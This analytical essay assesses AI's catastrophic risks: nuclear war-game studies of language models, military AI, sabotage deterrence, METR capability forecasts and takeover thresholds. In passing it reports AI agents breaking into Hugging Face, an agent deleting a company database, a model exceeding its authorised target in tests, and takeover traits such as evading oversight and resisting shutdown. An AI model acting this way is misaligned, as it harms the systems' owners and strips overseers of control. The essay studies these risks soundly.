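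A second opinion on an attack warning helps only if it is independent. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, and a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000 but never misses a real attack. A warning is then real about 1% of the time. If a separate sensor with the same error rate agrees, the chance that the attack is real rises to 91%. If an AI that has read the first sensor's data agrees instead, the chance may stay close to 1%, although the officer on duty may feel as sure as if two sensors had agreed. False alarms are also more dangerous in a crisis, when warnings are more credible. If the chance of a real attack rises to one in 1,000 a day, a single warning is real half the time.

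### Would officers question the advice?

People tend to accept wrong advice from automated systems, which psychologists call automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

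The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which made almost no difference to the public. In the easier rounds, where the right answer was visible, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps people trust AI to the right degree. But the cadets were also better at the task to begin with. Before receiving any advice, they got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public, and people who are sure of an answer have less reason to change it. A classroom exercise also does not reproduce the fear of a real attack.

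Better AI may not solve the problem. Earlier research that the paper cites found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate, presumably because they stop checking it. People can also make deadly mistakes by distrusting a system that is right. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

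### Language models in war games

To test what advice the models might give, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of invented countries (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*). In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. They ran each model ten times in each of three starting situations.

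All five models tended to build up their armed forces, and some runs escalated suddenly with no obvious pattern. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 took nuclear action in 0.1% to 0.2% of their moves, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, took nuclear action in about 7% of its moves. It once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack.

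Simple instructions can change such results. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model. When they asked it to think privately about de-escalation before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But the result also shows how much the model's advice depends on the wording of a request, and an officer who wants to win may word the request differently.

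In the best-known experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games (Payne 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

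In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a random accident built into the game turned it into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate much more readily under a deadline. It reached the level of tactical use in one of its six open-ended games, but in all eight with a deadline. A model that looks cautious in one test may therefore be dangerous in another. However, the deadlines came with different stories. In one, the model read that the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the deadline's effect cannot be fully separated from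 the story's.

Escalation was often good play in these games, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Civilian deaths did not count against a player. Two of the actions above the threshold for tactical use are threats, so a weapon may have exploded in fewer than 95% of games.

A larger study found much more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios written by experts and asked every question five times. In the 76 crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

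GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference must come largely from the task. Repetition explains part of it. The average game lasted about 16 turns, and a model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in 28% of 16-turn games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules, the stories and an opponent that also escalates.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An officer who asked a question only once would not see this variation. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues' *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear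 strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

Neither study had people play the same scenarios, so it is hard to say whether these rates are high. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

### What would governments delegate?

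The main objection to all these experiments is that a model's choices in a game do not show what a government would let it decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader, elected or authoritarian, would hand AI the most important decision of their life. American law calls for human control of nuclear decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the same principle in 2024. Armies also have little use for AI in this role, because nuclear weapons are mostly aimed at large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

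This is persuasive about the order to launch, but less so about everything that happens before it. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all but Israel and North Korea) have promised to keep people in control, but that models may still influence which assessments and options reach those people. For example, a president who would never ask a chatbot whether to launch might still read a summary that a staff officer wrote with a chatbot's help.

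AI Frontiers argues that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, miscalculation and the speed at which machines act.

In an arms race, each side feels less safe as its rival spends more. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads to the American 3,700, but leaders seem to think that falling that far behind in AI would leave them helpless, perhaps permanently. So they may treat a rival's progress in AI as an emergency even if it has no military use yet.

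Leaders can miscalculate because of false information or false confidence. Pakistani and American leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them. A rival's AI systems are also harder to assess than its ships or missiles, which spies can count. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and those errors contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. If leaders now believe that AI favours whoever attacks first, they may act on this before anyone knows whether it is true.

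In this argument, machine speed mostly means weapons that leave people less time to decide. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and respond. Missiles that glide and steer around defences could reduce that to less than ten minutes, in part because radars detect them later. The six-minute check of 1979 would use up most of that time. AI's contribution is easy to overstate, because warheads could steer with much simpler computers in the 1980s, and missiles launched from a submarine near the coast could already arrive in about ten minutes.

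### The evidence from 2026

The war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026 shows how militaries now use AI. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about 15 an hour. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that American commanders relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to identify targets, and that they received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. In earlier use, 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

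Nothing in either account suggests that AI helped decide whether to go to war or had any role in nuclear decisions. To that extent the war supports AI Frontiers' argument. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas a nuclear-armed opponent could mistake a conventional strike for an attempt to destroy its nuclear arsenal. Its radars, satellites and command posts may serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and some of its missiles can carry either kind of warhead.

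Suppose an army strikes 10,000 targets in such a country and AI-assisted analysis misidentifies one in 1,000, or ten in total. If each mistake has a 1% chance of hitting something that the opponent considers part of its nuclear force, the chance of at least one such strike is almost 10%. These mistakes could happen even if a person approved every target, and a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches would not prevent them.

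An accident could also begin outside the armed forces. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese military network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe that a test had gone wrong. That would be hard to judge, especially during a crisis, because a spy, a saboteur and a runaway agent can leave similar traces.

### When striking first looks attractive

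Leaders might also start a war deliberately if AI seemed to give them an advantage that would not last. Nuclear deterrence depends on the fact that some weapons would survive a surprise attack, mainly because they are on submarines or mobile launchers that an enemy cannot find. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI could make the oceans "transparent" or find every mobile launcher. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of Scale AI.)

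A modest improvement in tracking would not make an attack safe. The table gives the chance of finding every launcher, assuming the attacker finds each one independently.

| Chance of finding each launcher | All of 10 launchers | All of 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of finding each of 100 launchers would probably still miss at least one and face retaliation, and one surviving missile could destroy a city. Submarines are also hard to find because AI can only interpret what sensors detect, and seawater blocks most light and radio waves. But the chances of finding each launcher may not be independent. A new method that detects one submarine might detect all of them, so detection could improve suddenly after a long period of slow progress.

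Better tracking could make an accidental war more likely long before it made a deliberate attack sensible. A government that suspects its launchers are becoming easier to track may keep them on higher alert, let local commanders fire them, or plan to launch as soon as a warning arrives. Each of these choices leaves less time for someone like Petrov to recognize a false alarm.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe weapons that would give a state a great advantage without removing its opponent's nuclear deterrent, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys critical infrastructure. Such a cyberweapon is closer to what present systems can do, given the hacking skill that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. But a government relying on it would have to expect it to work in many networks at once, and would still risk nuclear retaliation. A cyberattack may tempt leaders mainly because it looks less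 drastic than bombing, though a long power failure might do its victims as much harm.

### Sabotage between rivals

A state that fears a rival's future AI might attack the project developing it. A paper by Hendrycks and colleagues calls the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to gain sole control of a superintelligence, its rivals have reason to stop it, because success would leave them at its mercy and failure could release an AI that nobody controls. They could secretly corrupt the model's training or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. The paper argues that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers and could keep the peace if they manage it carefully. It recommends that they explain in advance how they would escalate, build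 data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker partly because a nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, while it is much harder to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence or when a large training run becomes a bid for dominance. A government could bomb a project that was years from success. It could also mistake an ordinary software fault for a rival's sabotage, because secret sabotage is meant to look like a fault. The threat of sabotage may discourage reckless projects, but it also adds another way for a false alarm to start a war.

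### Accident and intent compared

Here too, an accident generally requires a smaller increase in capability than deliberate use does. An accident can happen when people trust a system too much, even if the system isn't reliable enough for a leader to use in a planned attack.

| Route to war | What AI would contribute | Capability increase over late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm or wrong target | An error that people act on | None |
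| Crisis that outruns its leaders | Fast analysis and advice on both sides | None or small; access matters more |
| Sabotage of a rival's AI project | Fear of what the project will produce | None, if the fear is strong enough |
| Large cyberattack as an opening blow | Dependable access to many defended networks at once | Probably small to moderate |
| Strike that destroys a nuclear arsenal | Almost perfect tracking of hidden forces | Large, along with better sensors |

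These are judgments rather than measurements, and even if AI could contribute to a war without any new capability, that does not make a war likely. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 happened without modern AI, and people kept both from escalating. The risk of an accidental war would depend less on new capabilities than on how many warning, targeting and planning systems use AI, and whether the people who rely on them can still check the AI's answers against an independent source in the time they have.

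## How far are present systems from the threshold?

Several routes to war seem to require no AI more capable than present systems. Present systems are furthest from causing a disaster that an AI plans and carries out by itself against people who resist it, and most published estimates are about that case.

### The distance in hours of work

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long professionals take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates this by timing paid professionals on software tasks, having the model attempt each task six times, and plotting its success rate against task length. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months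 since 2019. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the *AI 2027* forecasters called this "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

An online essay from 2025 used the time horizon to estimate how large a breakthrough would make AI dangerous. It assumed that an AI acting alone would need at least one working year, or 2,000 hours of skilled work, to kill 100 million people. Models at the time could do tasks of about two hours, so the horizon had to grow a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. At two doublings a year, that would take five years. Growing that much in six months would take about five breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The essay put the chance of that at about 3%.

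The calculation soon went out of date. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks about a working week long and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

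| Starting horizon | Gain needed to reach 2,000 hours | Doublings | Time per doubling | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (2025) | 1,000-fold | 10 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 16 hours (March 2026) | 125-fold | 7 | 4 months | 28 months |
| 16 hours (March 2026) | 125-fold | 7 | 89 days | 20 months |
| 40 hours (November 2026) | 50-fold | 5.6 | 3.6 months | 20 months |

The last row points to mid-2028, about two years earlier than the original estimate. The result depends little on the 2,000-hour figure, which the writer considered a minimum. If the disaster took ten working years instead of one, the horizon would have to double another 3.3 times, which would take only one more year at the present pace.

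### What the hours leave out

A 50% success rate is too low for most plans with several stages. If the 2,000 hours consist of ten independent 200-hour stages, a model with a 200-hour horizon would complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. Retries would help only partly, because a model can fail some tasks every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

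The longest horizons are the least certain. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A model that completes almost every task in a test could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. The November update added much longer tasks, so the 40-hour figure comes from a slightly different test than the older figures. METR also compares models with people new to a project, who take longer than the project's regular staff would.

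On real work, the distance looks greater. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on that work is probably a little under three hours. Going from 2.5 hours to 2,000 would take 9.6 doublings, or about three years at 3.6 months each. Progress on real tasks may be slower. In March the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length they can handle at a given success rate had at least doubled in seven months. If it only doubled, reaching 2,000 hours at that pace would take more than five years.

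*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over to the models as the models improved. Naam says the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. The length of internal OpenAI tasks that the models can complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

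The lack of a single scale for capability limits any such estimate. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a unit like the degree Celsius, which always stands for the same change. A fiftyfold increase in task length therefore doesn't measure how much a model's abilities must improve. Year-long work might require several new skills, or it might follow quickly once a model can plan a month ahead and correct its own mistakes.

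### A campaign or an accident

The longest part of the work that cannot be split up may be a better measure of how hard a disaster is to cause than the total amount of work. One reader of the 2025 essay objected that AI can already do some jobs that would take a person years, such as writing a billion words of fiction, because they divide into short pieces. METR similarly would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people or copies of a model could share the work.

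The reader thought that a model with a reliable horizon of one month would be no more limited by the length of a task than people are, and that a week might conceivably be enough. Their example was simultaneous cyberattacks on critical infrastructure around the world. They thought that models in 2025 lacked the programming skill, the unmonitored computing power and the ability to follow a plan without blundering, and that a model would also need to have such an attack as a goal. A working month is only about two doublings from 40 hours, or seven months at the present pace. But the reader meant a month of reliable work, a much higher standard than success half the time.

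The calculation therefore gives a rough date for when an AI acting alone could carry out a planned campaign. It gives no lower limit for accidents, which don't require anyone to carry out a disaster as a task. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, and the trading programs of 2010 could not have finished any of METR's tasks. The essay also explicitly excluded attacks by people with AI help, who can do the long-range planning themselves.

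### The traits a takeover would need

Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, measured the distance in a different way. Baum took six abilities that earlier writers had considered important for taking over the world, added dangerous goals as a seventh trait, and compared the list with the language models of the time. In simplified form, the risk is

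R = P(the AI can take over) × P(it does so and causes a catastrophe, given that it can)

The six abilities determine the first probability and the goals determine the second. Baum did not try to calculate a number because the abilities depend on one another. For example, a system could use money to buy computing power or persuasion to obtain a password. Baum judged the chance that 2024 models could take over to be "low—perhaps very low".

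| Trait | Baum's assessment in 2024 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own abilities | Large gap | AI speeds up research at leading developers, but people direct it |
| Strategy | Poor even at basic planning | Agents pursued an attack for days, but models still lack judgment |
| Manipulating people | Promising, with doubts about invented facts | Agents recruited other agents, which is weaker evidence about people |
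| Hacking | A tool for people, unable to run an attack alone | Much of the gap has closed |
| Inventing technology | A tool for human researchers | Help with open problems in mathematics, by OpenAI's account |
| Earning money | Promising, but developers were losing money | Wider commercial use, still with failures on long tasks |
| Dangerous goals | Uncertain | Some agents left their assigned tasks |

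Hacking has changed the most. Baum thought that models would need further abilities before they could carry out attacks by themselves, and OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026. Baum considered strategy the most important trait. The evidence in 2024 that models were weak at it included GPT-4's failure to write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order, such as "Alice likes Bob". Models have improved a lot since then, but strategy requires judgment, which METR still finds weak. Their judgment is also improving. According to Newsroom America, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas the models of a year earlier were clearly below it.

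The evidence about goals is mixed. In a test that OpenAI modelled on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). This result is encouraging, but a developer that builds a test around a known failure may fix that failure without fixing others like it.

The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026, written by a large international group of experts, concluded that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real systems and resisting being shut down. The report came out early in the year, before the July attack, in which agents gained access to a real company's systems. Nobody has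 shown that agents could also keep that access for months or prevent people from switching them off.

Baum and the report both considered an outcome far worse than several thousand deaths, so severe harm could occur before the gaps on either list close.

### The Critical rating

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first time it had given any of its models that rating. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a "High" ability would significantly worsen existing ways of causing severe harm, and a "Critical" one could create a way without precedent. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given tools, it can do either of two things without human help:

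- find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended systems and write working attacks that use them;
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Models rated High need safeguards before release, while models rated Critical also need them during development. The July attack shows why safeguards during development matter, since it began in an internal test and mainly involved an unreleased model.

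The rating suggests that a lack of skill no longer prevents a severe cyberattack, but an attacker would still need a version of the model that complies with harmful requests, and would have to keep many victims from recovering quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks, so the test can no longer measure how much its successors improve. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

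### When one gain brings on the next

A small gain in capability would matter far more if it allowed AI systems to make the next gain themselves, a process researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. The smallest increase sufficient for severe harm would then be the one that started this process, even if causing that harm required far greater capability.

Suppose each doubling of capability makes AI research s times as fast, and each new doubling takes h times as much research as the previous one. Each doubling then takes h/s times as long as the one before. If s is larger than h, the doublings get faster, and progress is self-sustaining in the sense that AI's help outweighs the growing difficulty. If h is larger, progress slows despite AI's help. The table applies this to the 5.6 doublings between 40 and 2,000 hours, starting from a doubling time of 3.6 months.

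| h/s | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 months |
| 1.0 | 20 months |
| 1.1 | 26 months |

At a ratio of 0.8, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 18 months, so something else, such as the supply of computer chips, would have to end the process. The ratio matters most near 1, as k does in a chain of failures.

AI can speed up research a great deal without making it self-sustaining. Suppose experiments that AI cannot speed up take half of a project's time. If AI makes the rest of the work 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI made the rest instant, the project would go only twice as fast.

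*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two thresholds after a workshop with 20 experts. A developer crosses the lower one when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. OpenAI seems close to this threshold. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to keep their agents for three months, though this is an opinion about a hypothetical trade, not a measurement of output.

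The higher threshold requires AI agents that can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with help from only a handful of people with general technical skills. They must also do so with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues define catastrophic capabilities as enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people, and they note that AI may never cross this threshold. If it did, a stolen model could be fairly harmless on the day of the theft and extremely dangerous months later, so testing its abilities on that first day would understate the danger.

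### What the laboratories measure

In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That is no longer true. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of the question so far. It found that Anthropic's R&D pace had about doubled and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2.

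The estimate that the pace of progress has doubled is uncertain. On Anthropic's own capability index, progress sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports that other analyses of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR notes that the earlier pace may have been unusually low and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement (Infobae). In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not necessarily make a faster company.

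Even a true doubling does not show that the process is self-sustaining. To show that, METR would have to know whether each new model speeds up research by more than the work gets harder. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions. By his summary, one of them is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

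Anthropic described how much AI was speeding up its research differently in public and in private. In August it told the public that the speedup was real "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that July's models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

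OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller acceleration. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of a widely used capability index, about 17% more than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of jobs that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers also said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If progress is limited by the supply of good ideas, faster programming will eventually stop speeding it up.

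Some experts fear a catastrophe within a year. Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes this as an outlier even among people who fear an AI takeover, most of whom have timelines of a few years. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. These warnings deserve attention because both men follow the field closely, but they rely heavily on METR's redacted study.

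### Would the weakest sufficient system come first?

If AI improves in small steps, the first system able to cause a catastrophe will be barely capable of it. Supporters of this view draw an analogy with human evolution, arguing that humans may be close to the least intelligent species that could build a technological civilisation. Evolution is slow, and humans were the first species to pass the threshold. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence is unlikely to be the cause of a catastrophe, since weaker systems will have had the chance to cause one earlier.

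Critics respond by comparing AI to a uranium pile, which gives off little radiation until it can sustain a chain reaction and then gives off a great deal. The first pile to give off a lethal dose could therefore give off many times that dose. An AI that could improve itself might likewise pass quickly from harmless to far beyond the threshold for severe harm. The critics add that developers do not advance in tiny steps, because a training run is too expensive to repeat just to make a model a tenth larger. An AI with hostile goals might also prefer to wait. If it had a 99% chance of success now and a better one after another week of improvement, it would gain by waiting, unless a rival might act first.

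The evidence is mixed on how much each new model improves on the last. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models that arrive one or two months apart would differ by a fairly small step, about 20% to 50%. But OpenAI's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, show little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge leap to GPT-6.2, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. However, perplexity leaves out the later stages of training, which accounted for most of the progress in those three years.

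The uranium comparison fits self-sustaining AI research, which may have a critical point, but not a faulty agent that deletes data or an adviser that confirms a false alarm, because neither has to improve itself to do harm. The argument from small steps is stronger for accidents and for attacks that people direct. Weaker models are also cheaper and more numerous, so there are many more occasions for one to contribute to a disaster.

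The system that causes a catastrophe may be well above the minimum capability required. A model may have the necessary ability for years before anyone gives it the access it would need, or before enough organisations depend on it. By then its successors will be in use, and one of them may cause the catastrophe instead.

### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that these distances are longer than they look. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged buildings, machines and jobs to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous, because regulators and customers demand proof that it works. They also distinguish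 an AI's capability from its power to affect the world, and argue that people can limit that power even if capability keeps growing. Since nobody can predict which risks will prove serious, they recommend resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage from many kinds of failure.

Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Models do worse on real work than on tests, and Kapoor told reporters that he was not surprised when METR found models weak at open-ended tasks. No AI accident or attack has come close to a severe outcome, and Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and recovered from it. Some who share this view also trust markets more than they trust insiders. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* contrasts people who look at market indicators with those who listen to AI companies' employees. But share prices are a better guide to profits than to disasters,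 because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who own no shares in the company responsible.

The argument is weakest for the AI companies themselves, where adoption has been very fast. Between September and October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use rose by 62%, to about $2,400 at list prices. If AI research ever becomes self-sustaining, it will happen inside companies like these, so slow adoption in hospitals and factories will not delay it. The July attack did not depend on customers either.

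Slow adoption of AI protects people better against accidents than against attacks. A hospital that has never bought an AI system can still lose its records to an AI-driven worm, and its patients can still catch a virus that someone made with AI help.
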